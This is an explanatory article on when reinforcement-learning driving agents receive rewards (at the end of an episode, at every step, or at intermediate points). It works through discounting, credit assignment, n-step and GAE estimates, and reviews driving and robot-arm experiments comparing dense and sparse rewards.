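# End-of-episode and per-step rewards in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

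## What does it mean to choose when a driving agent is rewarded?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In autonomous driving, the program, or agent, controls a car, usually in a simulator. The agent tries different actions without being shown the right steering angle or the right moment to brake. The simulator returns rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

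Whoever writes the formula for that reward must decide whether the simulator gives it once at the end of the drive, at every moment, or at chosen points along the way. People usually expect more frequent rewards to speed up learning and to tie the car more closely to the designer's intended driving style. Both effects are plausible, but neither follows from timing alone, because a designer who rewards the car more often usually starts rewarding different things as well.

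### One drive, 300 decisions

Suppose a car has to cover 300 metres of city street to reach a goal. It drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and chooses its steering and pedal inputs ten times a second. The drive takes 30 seconds and 300 decisions, and the car moves one metre between decisions.

In each *step*, the car observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which may be zero. An *episode* is one attempt at the drive, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the car observes into an action. In modern systems it is a neural network, and during training it normally produces a probability for each possible action, so the car may brake at a gap in traffic on one attempt and go at the same gap on another. The car needs this variation to learn how much reward each choice leads to.

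In OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of the field, the agent's goal is to maximise its cumulative reward, the *return*. Counted from step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$, the return is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. If gamma is 1, every reward counts in full. If it is 0.99, a reward that arrives one second (ten steps) later counts for about 0.90 of its full value. OpenAI gives an intuitive reason for discounting, that cash now is better than cash later, and a mathematical one, that a sum of rewards with no final step may otherwise grow without limit. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a study of simple rewards for driving, left out any term for arriving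 quickly because a discount factor already makes a late reward worth less than an early one.

Because training aims to maximize the return, a well-trained car will accept a lower reward now for higher rewards later. For example, braking for a pedestrian reduces progress at the current step but avoids a collision that would end the drive.

The *value function* is a learned estimate of the return a car can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its current policy. Suppose two cars are each 20 metres from the goal, one on a clear road and the other with a cyclist swerving across its path. Neither has yet received a reward for arriving, but a good value function assigns the first car a higher value. If a car's value falls sharply from one step to the next, the algorithm can treat the last action as a probable mistake without waiting for a crash. The value function is itself learned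 from rewards, so it is not much help early in training, when the car has received few of them.

One algorithm and two simulators recur in the experiments. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that improves a policy from its own recent driving and limits how much each update can change it. CARLA is an open-source 3D simulator with towns, traffic, weather and simulated sensors. nuPlan is a lighter, two-dimensional simulator that builds 15-second scenes from recorded real traffic.

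### What ends an episode

Designers who reward a driving agent at the end of an episode have a good deal of freedom to choose when the episode ends. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aradi, 2020) lists three ways for an episode to finish: the car completes the task, the number of steps reaches a preset limit, or a terminating condition occurs. A terminating condition means that the car can no longer complete the task or has made an unacceptable mistake, typically a collision or a departure from the lane.

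*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) collects the end conditions from around 100 papers that use CARLA, and they vary widely. Some papers end the episode when the car strays two or three metres from its intended path, and some end it when the car has stood still for too long, commonly 30 to 60 seconds. Time limits range from 8 seconds for crossing an intersection to 300 seconds for a whole route. On the 300-metre drive, a 30-second standstill rule would let the car sit at the kerb for as long as the whole drive should take.

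An end condition can also do the work of a penalty. Jaeger and colleagues pay for progress along the route and end the episode at any major infraction, so a car that crashes loses whatever it would have earned on the remaining road. If the 300-metre drive pays 1/300 for each metre, a crash at the halfway point forfeits half the total before the designer has written any collision penalty at all. (They do subtract a small extra amount for collisions and red lights.)

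Aradi describes a variant that stops the episode before the accident, for example when the car points too far away from the direction of the track or gets too close to another vehicle. This signals failure earlier and speeds up training, though Aradi warns that such rules need careful design. For example, a rule against coming within a metre of another vehicle also ends attempts in which the car would have squeezed past a parked van without touching it, so the car never learns that it could.

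### Aradi's three options

On the timing of the reward itself, Aradi sets out three strategies and expects designers to mix them.

A designer can give the reward only at the end of the episode and discount it back to the earlier situations and actions. On the 300-metre drive, the first 299 steps give no reward and the last gives, say, 1 for arriving. Aradi writes that this may slow learning but minimises "the human-driven shaping of the policy". The reward for arriving does not depend on lane position or following distance, so the car can find its own way of getting there.

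Alternatively, the designer can evaluate the situation and reward the car at every step. The car then gets 300 pieces of feedback per drive and, according to Aradi, learns significantly faster. But the choice of reward strongly affects the car's strategy, and sometimes keeps it from finding a better overall solution than the one the designer had in mind. For example, a reward for staying near the lane centre discourages the car from moving over for a cyclist, even when moving over is the better way to drive.

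The agent can also receive rewards less often than every step but before the episode ends, either at set periods or distances or when the car makes a good or bad decision. Aradi lists no advantages or drawbacks for this option, and cites only one study that rewards by distance, a lane-keeping study by Fehér and colleagues. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), which trains driving policies under two different rewards, includes an example of rewarding events. In its overtaking task, one of the two rewards includes a bonus when the car passes the vehicle ahead and a second bonus when it has passed and returned to its original lane.

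The classification is useful and the claims attached to it are reasonable, but Aradi cites no experiment showing that the options differ in learning speed or in the resulting behaviour. Udugama (2023), in *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, repeats the three options in nearly the same terms, also without an experiment, so the second survey adds no evidence for the claims. Measurements are needed to establish how much faster agents learn with per-step rewards, on which tasks and with which algorithm, and whether they end up driving worse.

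Delavari and colleagues label each common reward term as *sparse* (zero at almost every step) or *dense* (informative at most steps). Penalties for collisions and rewards for reaching the goal are sparse, while rewards for keeping a target speed, staying near the lane centre and pointing in the right direction are dense. Collision penalties, speed terms and lane-centre terms are among the most frequent, so many CARLA agents train on a mixture of sparse and dense rewards. Since a collision usually ends the episode, its penalty is in effect an end-of-episode reward, even when it is part of a formula that the simulator evaluates at every step.

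When an agent receives both end-of-episode and per-step rewards, their sizes matter as much as their timing. Suppose the agent earns 1 for completing the 300-metre drive and up to 0.1 per step for good style. Over 300 steps, the style rewards can add up to 30, which is thirty times the reward for arriving (ignoring the discount).

### When the reward arrives and what it measures

Aradi warns that the choice of per-step reward shapes the strategy. This warning is about the reward's content, meaning what the designer decided to measure. A designer can change the content of a reward without changing its timing, and vice versa.

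Rewards for progress show most clearly that designs can reward roughly the same thing at different times. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. Its progress category includes designs that reward the agent only for reaching the goal, a design by Paleja and colleagues that also rewards it at 40% and 60% of the way, and designs that reward distance or speed at every step.

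It is just as common for two rewards to share a schedule but differ in content. Jaeger and colleagues reward the car at each step for the percentage of the route it has just completed, and reduce that reward by a factor if the car is, for instance, speeding. The designs they criticise also reward the car at each step, but for closeness to a "desired" speed, position and orientation computed by hand-written rules. Their own reward leaves the manner of driving mostly open, while these designs reward the car for agreeing with those rules, whether or not the rules are good. Some designers go further and, as Aradi notes, reward the car for staying close to recorded driving or to a reference model, which fits poorly with the idea of learning by trial and error.

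End rewards vary in the same way. *Driving Beyond Privilege* includes a very simple one for its lane-following task, which is 1 if the car finishes within two metres of the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise. An end reward can also be detailed. CARLA's main metric, the driving score, is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that covers 80% of its route and commits one infraction with a factor of 0.65 scores 52 out of 100. If the agent received this score once, after the drive, it would be an end reward that reflects many of the designer's opinions about infractions.

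On the 300-metre drive the two decisions combine like this:

| When the simulator pays | Content: share of the route covered | Content: the designer's idea of good style |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | Metres covered divided by 300 | One mark for the whole drive, with deductions for hard braking and for straying from the lane centre |
| At every step | 1/300 for each metre | A mark for being close to 10 metres per second and to the lane centre |
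| Every 30 metres | 1/10 at each point | A mark for speed and lane position since the last point |

With a discount factor of 1, the three progress schemes give the same total reward for the same drive. For example, a car that crashes just past the 150-metre point gets 0.5 from each. The schemes differ only in when they give the reward, so if one trains a better driver than another, the timing is the reason. The pass-or-fail reward can give a different total, because it gives nothing for half a drive. Replacing it with 1/300 per metre therefore changes the timing and also adds partial credit.

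Even a simple progress reward requires care in choosing what the simulator measures. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that many per-step versions reward speed or distance travelled in any direction, so a car earns reward even while driving away from its goal. They favour rewarding distance along the planned route.

The separation is harder to keep for safety. There is no collision to penalise until one happens, so a designer who wants a safety reward at every step has to measure something else, such as time-to-collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit another vehicle if both kept their current speed and direction. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a penalty that applies whenever this time falls below a threshold and grows as it shrinks further. The agent receives this penalty earlier than it would a collision penalty, but also receives it for close calls that end harmlessly.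 Adding such rewards to the task's own reward to guide learning is called *reward shaping*.

Published systems often differ in both when they give rewards and what they reward, which makes them hard to compare. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, the dense reward for lane following includes a penalty that grows with the square of the car's distance from the lane centre, while the sparse reward for the same task ignores lane position. Suppose a car trained on the dense reward learns sooner than one trained on the sparse reward, but then holds the middle of its lane too rigidly. The faster learning might come from the frequent feedback. The rigidity almost certainly comes from the lane-centre penalty, and a designer could produce it with a single reward at the end of the drive, based on the car's average distance from the centre.

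## How does a reward paid at the end reach the decisions that earned it?

Take the 300-metre drive again, and suppose the car earns 1 for arriving and nothing before that. Every term of the return except the last is then zero, so the return from step $t$ is the arrival reward, shrunk once for each step still to go:

$$G_t = \gamma^{300-t}$$

The last decision gets full credit and a decision one second earlier gets $\gamma^{10}$. The first decision of the drive comes 299 steps before the reward (call it 300), and its share depends heavily on gamma:

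| Gamma | Arrival reward seen from the first step | Rough horizon | Horizon at ten decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.74 | 1,000 steps | 100 seconds |
| 0.99 | 0.049 | 100 steps | 10 seconds |
| 0.95 | 0.0000002 | 20 steps | 2 seconds |

If arrival is the only reward, raising it from 1 to 20 doesn't change the ranking of all possible ways of driving. The shrinkage from discounting matters when the arrival reward becomes small relative to something else, such as noise or other rewards. In the earlier example, style rewards of up to 0.1 per step added up to as much as thirty times the arrival reward before discounting. With a gamma of 0.99, seen from the first step, they add up to as much as about 190 times the discounted arrival reward, because they start immediately and the arrival reward comes last.

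The horizon in the table is a rule of thumb, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026), a study of engine control, uses it to set the discount factor. Rewards lose weight gradually with distance, so with a gamma of 0.99, a reward at the horizon, 100 steps away, still counts for 37% of its size. But at the start of a five-minute route of 3,000 steps, the arrival reward counts for less than a trillionth of its size.

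The horizon is also measured in steps rather than seconds. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) points out that the standard formulation does not account for physical time. If the car decides twenty times a second instead of ten, the same 30-second drive takes 600 steps instead of 300. With gamma still at 0.99, the value of the arrival reward at the first step drops from 0.049 to 0.0024. The engine study avoids this by fixing the horizon in physical time and deriving gamma from it. At twenty decisions a second, a 10-second horizon is 200 steps, so gamma has to rise to 0.995, which restores the value to about 0.05. Learning is still harder than before, because twice as many decisions could have contributed to the arrival.

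### Waiting for the end, or passing value back

The formula defines how much credit each step should receive. A learning algorithm can assign that credit in two basic ways.

*Monte Carlo* methods wait for the episode to finish, compute the actual return from every step, and move each estimate towards it. In the notation of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, slightly simplified, the update for a situation $s_t$ is

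$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)$$

where $V$ is the value function and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that one update closes. After the first successful drive, all 300 situations along the way get a higher value at once.

*Bootstrapping* methods do not wait. After each step they use the value of the next situation as a stand-in for the rest of the drive:

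$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)$$

Q-learning works this way, except that it estimates a value for each action in each situation and updates that estimate using the value of the best action available at the next step.

With an end reward, bootstrapping starts slowly. Suppose all values are zero and the car completes a 300-step drive. At steps 1 to 299, the reward and the next situation's value are both zero, so only step 300 gains value. On the next successful drive, step 299 also gains a little, because the situation after it now has some value. If the car repeats the same drive, the value of the first step stays at zero until the 300th success. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 3,000 successes to get halfway to its correct value, whereas the Monte Carlo update takes seven.

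Real systems do better than this. A neural network that raises the value of one situation also raises it for similar ones, and many algorithms store past drives and replay them, so a single success can be used in many updates. The delay still slows learning. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that one-step bootstrapping can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. In the example above, where every drive passes through the same situations, the number grows only in proportion to the delay. RUDDER's method moves the reward to the earlier steps that contributed to it, without changing which policy is best.

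Seven drives were enough for Monte Carlo only because every drive was identical and successful. Suppose the car brakes correctly for a pedestrian at step 40 and runs into a van at step 250. The return from step 40 is zero, so the update lowers the value of a situation the car handled well. On another drive, the car may nearly hit the pedestrian, reach the goal anyway, and get full credit. These errors cancel out eventually, but that can take many drives. If good braking raises the success rate from 50% to 52%, the car needs about 5,000 drives with good braking and 5,000 without before the difference is twice its standard error.

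*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trade-off as one between bias and variance. A Monte Carlo return is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but it has high variance because it depends on everything that happens until the end of the episode. A bootstrapped target has low variance because it depends on only one random step, but it is biased for as long as the value function is wrong. The survey recounts a 1988 experiment by Richard Sutton in which bootstrapping learned faster than Monte Carlo, and from less data, on a random walk with five states. Bootstrapping passes value back one step at a time, which takes few updates across five states. When an episode has 300 steps and a reward only at the end, Monte Carlo can easily learn faster.

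### Mixing the two

Most practical algorithms fall between one-step updates and full-episode returns. An *n-step return* adds up the next $n$ actual rewards and uses the value function to estimate the rest. With $n = 10$, the arrival reward moves back ten steps per successful drive instead of one, so it can reach the first decision after 30 successes.

Two papers on long tasks examine what this gains and costs. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares one-step and n-step versions of Q-learning that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The one-step version built up large errors as each estimate inherited the errors of the next, and tuning its settings did not cure this. N-step returns helped considerably more. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) derives an approximate formula for the squared error at the start of a task of $H$ steps:

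$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2$$

$L$ is the average squared error of a single update, and $\bar{A}$ is the average amount by which the recorded actions were worse than those the current policy would choose. As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks because the value passes back through fewer estimates, but the second term grows because the n-step return includes rewards that followed from the recorded driving rather than the current policy's. For one-step updates, the second term is zero and the error grows with the square root of $H$, to about 17 times the error of a single update for 300 steps. With $n = 10$, the bias in the second term is 270 times $\bar{A}$, so even slightly inferior recorded driving can cancel the gain. The paper concludes that no single $n$ suits every step. An algorithm such as PPO, which learns from its own recent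 driving, largely avoids this bias.

PPO normally uses a different mixture, *generalised advantage estimation*, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. The building block is the one-step surprise

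$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is positive when a step goes better than the value function predicted. The estimated advantage adds up the present and later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The extra setting $\lambda$ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0, only the immediate surprise counts, as in one-step bootstrapping. If it is 1, the sum equals the full Monte Carlo return minus the estimated value. For settings in between, surprises more than about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps ahead contribute little. With a gamma of 0.99 and a lambda of 0.95, that is about 17 steps, or 1.7 seconds of driving.

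With a 1.7-second window, a reward that comes after 30 seconds barely reaches the early decisions at first. If the value function is still zero everywhere, the only prediction error on the first successful drive occurs at arrival, and the first decision is credited with about a hundred-millionth of the reward. But Schulman and colleagues train the value function on complete returns, so that one success raises the value of situations along the whole drive. Once the value function has learned which situations tend to lead to arrival, prediction errors also occur during the drive, such as when the value drops sharply because the car has pulled out in front of a lorry. The end reward then reaches early decisions mainly through the value function, so the credit they receive is only as reliable as the value function is accurate.

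In the experiments, the best lambda was usually between 0.9 and 0.99, and a lambda of 0 gave poor results because of its bias. For a simulated robot learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. But the walking robots received a reward for forward speed at every step, so these values may not carry over to a car that is rewarded only when it arrives.

### When the car never arrives

Everything so far assumes that the car sometimes succeeds. If it never does, and the reward for failure is also zero, every return and every surprise is zero. The policy then has nothing to learn from, whatever the values of gamma and lambda. A larger arrival reward does not help because the car never receives it.

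An untrained car's chance of succeeding by luck falls steeply as mistakes that end the drive become more likely. Suppose the car has a 98% chance of avoiding such a mistake at each step. It completes all 300 steps with probability $0.98^{300}$, or about once in 430 attempts, and has a 90% chance of at least one success in its first 1,000 attempts. If the chance per step is 95%, it succeeds about once in 4.8 million attempts, and its chance of at least one success in 1,000 is 0.02%.

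Random variation in the car's actions during training helps little here, because a random action that lasts a tenth of a second rarely has much effect. Suppose the car has to wait two seconds for a gap in traffic, and at each step it brakes or accelerates with equal probability. It will brake twenty times in a row about once in a million tries. At twenty decisions a second, it would have to brake forty times in a row, which happens about once in a trillion tries.

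A crash penalty teaches a failing car not to crash, but the easiest way not to crash is to stay parked. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) discuss the objection that, under a heavy collision penalty, a car that correctly learns it is not yet safe enough to drive may get stuck not moving. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full size as the driving improves.

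### Why discounting puts the car in a hurry

Suppose now that the car has learned to arrive and can choose between two ways of driving. The careful way takes 600 steps and never crashes. The fast way takes 300 steps and crashes with probability $p$. Arrival pays 1 and a crash pays nothing. With a gamma of 0.99, the careful drive is worth $0.99^{600} = 0.0024$ at the start and a successful fast drive is worth $0.99^{300} = 0.049$. The fast way is better whenever

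$$(1-p) \times 0.049 > 0.0024$$

which holds for any $p$ up to about 95%. A car that maximises this return would accept nineteen crashes in twenty attempts to halve its travel time.

The calculation follows a method Knox and colleagues propose for testing rewards. They compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble between a better and a worse one, and find the probability at which the two options have the same expected reward. The designer can then ask whether any sensible person would accept that risk.

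The 95% figure follows from the discounting itself. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) uses the fact that discounting is equivalent to a constant risk that the episode will end. With a gamma of 0.99, the car behaves as if every step carried a 1% chance of the episode ending before it could collect any more reward. Over the 300 extra steps of the careful drive, that imaginary risk compounds to 95%, and the car accepts a real risk of the same size to avoid it.

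A designer can reduce the haste by penalising crashes or by raising gamma. The table gives the highest crash risk at which the fast way still wins, assuming that crashes happen halfway, at step 150:

| Gamma | Crash pays 0 | Crash pays −1 | Crash pays −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 17% | 2.1% |
| 0.999 | 26% | 12% | 2.1% |
| 0.9999 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The penalty is surprisingly effective at the lowest gamma because a crash at step 150 is discounted less than the arrival at step 300. If the crash came just before the goal, a penalty of 1 would lower the tolerated risk only to 48% instead of 17%. Even 2.1% is far too high a risk for a 300-metre drive, since it amounts to about one crash every 15 kilometres.

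Raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a large difference to a car that is still learning, even though it seems to have no effect in the last column. With a gamma of 0.99 and a penalty of 10, a car that crashes on more than about 2.2% of its fast drives would earn more by staying parked. At 0.999 the discounted arrival reward is large enough to justify more risk, so the threshold rises to 7.9% and the car has more room to practise.

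With a gamma of exactly 1, the fast and careful drives are both worth 1 on success, and no crash risk is worth taking to save time. Knox and colleagues regard this as the right way to specify a task that has an end, and treat discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm. Schulman and colleagues also take this view. They use gamma to reduce noise, and accept that any gamma below 1 biases learning even if the value function is perfect. But a car with no discount and no other reward for speed has no reason to hurry, and may use up the whole time limit. Jaeger and colleagues left out a reward term for arriving quickly and relied on discounting to encourage it.

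Raising gamma can make an agent switch from one choice to another and then back again. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which is close to zero when gamma is very small or close to 1 and reaches 12.5 at 0.5. The right branch beats the left only for intermediate values of gamma. An overtaking manoeuvre that gains time now and causes trouble later has the same structure, so raising gamma does not necessarily make driving steadily more cautious.

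### How large should the end reward be?

One recent design pays an end reward large enough to survive the discount and adds per-step rewards to guide the car in the meantime. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning*, train a car in CARLA to drift around race tracks, with a gamma of 0.995. At each step it can earn up to 20 for staying near a planned line, 40 for its heading, 20 for its sideslip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it moves) and 40 for its speed, so at most 120. For finishing a lap in $t$ seconds it earns

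$$R_{\text{finish}} = k\,e^{-0.2\,(t-T)}$$

where $T$ is the lap time that a separate planning program calculated as the optimum. The minus sign makes the formula point the right way: each second of delay cuts the reward by 18%, and a lap faster than $T$ earns more than $k$. (The accompanying text calls the finishing reward "fixed", which does not match the formula.)

The size of $k$ is less clear. A worked example uses 500,000, so that a lap four seconds slower than $T$ earns 224,664, but the list of training settings gives 100,000. The choice determines whether the finishing reward outweighs the per-step rewards. If the car makes ten decisions a second and the lap takes 46 seconds, the value of $T$ in the example, the per-step rewards are worth at most about 21,600 when discounted to the first step. On the same basis, the finishing reward is worth about 50,000 with the larger $k$ and only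 10,000 with the smaller one. With the smaller $k$, matching the plan can therefore be worth more at the start of the lap than finishing, even though the finishing reward is more than 800 times the largest per-step reward.

The finishing reward also has to fall quickly enough with lap time that the car can't gain by driving slowly to collect more per-step rewards. Near the reference time $T$, it does. With $k$ at 100,000, finishing a second late lowers the finishing reward by about 18,000, while the ten extra steps add at most 1,200. The finishing reward falls more slowly for slow laps, and beyond about 14 seconds behind $T$, an extra second lowers it by less than ten steps can add. How close the trained car comes to this point depends on $T$. Its laps on the smallest track averaged 45.4 seconds, just ahead of the 46 in the worked example but 12 seconds behind the planner's 33.1 in the results.

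The penalty for a crash or a rollover is $100{,}000 \times e^{-0.05t}$, which falls from about 95,000 after one second to 13,500 after 40. The text describes an inverse-square curve instead, but both curves fall over time, which fits the stated aim of discouraging early failures. A crash near the end of a lap is therefore penalized much less than one at the start, even before discounting reduces the penalty further.

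Zhao and colleagues compared cars trained with and without the end reward over 20 laps. Those trained with it had more consistent lap times and strayed less to the side. The learning algorithm bootstraps one step at a time, so the per-step rewards probably accounted for much of the early learning. The end reward also measured total lap time, which none of the per-step terms did, and the improvement may be due as much to this added information as to the timing of the reward.

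## Do per-step rewards learn faster, and do they end with better driving?

Zhao and colleagues gave a car per-step rewards and tested what an end-of-episode reward added. In *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios*, Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues (2020) instead started with an end-of-episode reward and tested the effect of adding smaller rewards along the way. Few driving experiments come closer to a direct test of reward timing.

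The experiments use recorded traffic rebuilt in CARLA. The learning car replaces one recorded car, and all the others follow their recorded paths. In one task, the car changes lane on a Californian highway. It succeeds if it spends at least a second within 30 centimetres of the target lane and within 10 degrees of the right heading. It fails if it collides, leaves both lanes or takes longer than ten seconds. In the other task, it drives through a German roundabout and must take the same exit as the original driver. It fails if it collides, strays more than three metres from the original path or takes more than 1.5 times as long as the original driver. The car makes ten decisions a second, so a lane change lasts at most 100 steps, a third as many as the 300-metre drive.

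The learning algorithm was a slightly modified PPO, and the car saw the road from above. Osiński and colleagues compared three reward schemes and tested each on 467 lane changes and 12,927 roundabout drives that they had kept out of training:

| Scheme | During the drive | At the end | Lane changes completed | Roundabouts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.1 for each of ten segments | 1 for success, −1 for failure | 82.8% | 91.4% |
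| Sparse | Nothing | 1 for success, −1 for failure | 74.1% | 82.9% |
| No failure penalty | 0.1 for each of ten segments | 1 for success, 0 for failure | 70.7% | 75.7% |

On the roundabouts, a segment is a tenth of the original driver's path. On the highway, it is a tenth of the sideways distance to the target lane, and the car loses 0.1 whenever it moves a segment further from that lane.

The sparse scheme learned more slowly but seemed to have caught up with the dense one by the end of training. On the test scenes, however, it was almost nine percentage points behind in both tasks.

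### What the comparison does not isolate

The dense scheme gives a reward at ten points along the way, so it is an intermediate reward in Aradi's classification. None of the cars received an informative reward at every step.

The dense scheme adds reward as well as changing when it arrives. A success earns 2 instead of 1. A car that crashes after nine of the ten roundabout segments gets −0.1 and a car that never sets off gets −1, whereas the sparse scheme gives both −1. Distinguishing near misses from hopeless attempts could help learning even if all the reward came at the end. Osiński and colleagues did not train a fourth car that received its segment rewards all at once after the drive, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of timing.

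Performance fell by 12 points on lane changes and 16 on roundabouts when the failure penalty was removed, a larger drop than when all ten segment rewards were removed. The two schemes with segment rewards had looked very similar in training. One possible reason for the gap is that the penalty makes finishing matter more. On a scale where failing at once is 0 and success is 100, a crash after nine segments scores 30 with the penalty and 45 without it. But the same crash scores 0 under the sparse scheme, which still did worse than the dense one, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

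Some of the gap may also be noise. The reward comparison gives one number per scheme and no measure of spread. Elsewhere in the paper, the same dense set-up averages 78.7% on lane changes and 86.2% on roundabouts over three runs, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 3.7 points. The car trained with sparse rewards trails those averages by 4.6 and 3.3 points, or about 1.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. The sparse results could also be unusually high or low, so the real gap may be larger or smaller. Dense rewards did better on both tasks, which is some evidence that they help, but the experiment does not establish a nine-point advantage.

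Comparisons this limited are normal in the field. Delavari and colleagues criticize experiments for covering only a small set of handcrafted rewards, and call for systematic studies of how reward design affects driving.

### Speed of learning

On speed, the experiments agree with Aradi: informative rewards along the way make learning faster. The cleanest measurement comes from robot arms. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to a target, with the same algorithm and settings for three rewards and 30 runs of each:

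- The *guiding* reward is minus the distance to the target at each step, and 1 inside the target.
- The *contact* reward is 1 for each step inside the target and 0 otherwise.
- The *minimum-time* reward is −1 at every step until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops, which ends the episode.

The arm learned fastest with the guiding reward, somewhat more slowly with the contact reward, and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also made its progress vary most. A study outside robotics, *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports the same order for an agent trained to align crystals.

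Vasan and colleagues call the minimum-time reward an extreme form of sparse reward, even though the arm receives it at every step. The reward never varies, so only the length of the episode shows whether the arm is doing well. Rewarding a car more often therefore does not speed up learning unless the rewards differ between good and bad driving.

Such a reward works only if the untrained agent succeeds by chance often enough. Klęsk, in *Double Q-Learning for a Simple Parking Problem* (2025), rules out a reward of −0.1 for each tenth of a second, which is the minimum-time reward on a different scale. The car has to stop completely within 41 centimetres and 11.25 degrees of the ideal position, and Klęsk argues that it is very unlikely to do so by chance. The argument is plausible, but Klęsk did not train a car on this reward.

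Vasan and colleagues found that about ten chance arrivals in the first 20,000 steps were enough for learning in their set-up. Four real robots that met this threshold learned to reach targets from camera images after 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience. The time limit affects the count. One arm averaged 13 chance arrivals with a 6-second limit and 7.8 with a 30-second limit, probably because an arm that gets stuck stays stuck for longer when the limit is longer.

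A parking study from Bosch shows what happens when chance arrivals are too rare. Tao, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios*, chose a mostly sparse reward because they considered dense parking rewards hard to design and prone to side effects. The car earns 3 for parking within 20 centimetres and 3 degrees, and loses 3 for a collision or for leaving the area. It also pays small penalties for idling, for changing direction and for each step. (The step penalty is only 0.01, but the average successful path is 19.2 metres long and the car moves 8 centimetres per step, so the penalty takes back at least 2.4 of the 3 points.)

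The car almost never learned to park when it was trained with PPO from the full starting distance. Tao and colleagues then used a curriculum, which started the car close to the bay and moved the start further away in eight stages. With the curriculum, the car parked in 62.7% of the layouts, and in 92.2% when it also chose its actions four steps at a time. They did not train a car on a dense reward, so the study does not show how much time a dense reward would have saved.

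### Final score on the training task

Faster learning does not reliably lead to better final performance. The crystal-alignment agent reached the same performance with either reward, over five runs each, and Osiński's car trained with sparse rewards seemed to catch up during training. In the robot-arm experiment, the arms trained on the minimum-time reward learned most slowly, but once trained they reached the easier target about three times as fast as the others and the harder one about twice as fast. Scored by the guiding reward, they matched the arms trained on it for the easier target and beat them for the harder one. On two real arms, though, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster.

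It is tempting to conclude that the guiding reward distorted the behaviour and the sparse reward did not. A comparison of the other two rewards suggests that something else was also going on. Suppose the fingertip arrives at step $n$ and stays in the target. With the gamma of 0.99 that Vasan and colleagues used, and ignoring the cut-off at 1,000 steps, the returns from the start are

$$G_{\text{contact}} = 100 \times 0.99^{n} \qquad\qquad G_{\text{minimum-time}} = 100 \times 0.99^{n} - 100$$

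The two rewards differ only by a constant, so arriving early earns the same advantage under both. The minimum-time arms still did better than the contact arms, probably because of other differences between the schemes. A minimum-time episode ends on arrival, so the arm soon starts on a new target. In the other two schemes an episode always lasts 1,000 steps, and an arm that has learned to reach the target spends most of those steps sitting in it. The minimum-time arm also had to come almost to a stop, which the others never had to practise. Driving episodes normally end on arrival whatever the reward, so a car may not gain the same advantage from a minimum-time reward.

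Sparse rewards can also lead to much worse driving. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which uses vision-language models to compute rewards, a comparison car trained on sparse penalties ended up almost stationary. Its collision rate was similar to the proposed system's, but its collisions per kilometre were extremely high because it covered so little distance. Another comparison car, trained on a weighted sum of speed, collision, lane-centre and steering terms, was the fastest of the comparison cars. It averaged 25 km/h and collided 2.71 times per kilometre. The two cars differ in so much besides reward timing that their results mainly show that either kind of reward can produce very poor driving.

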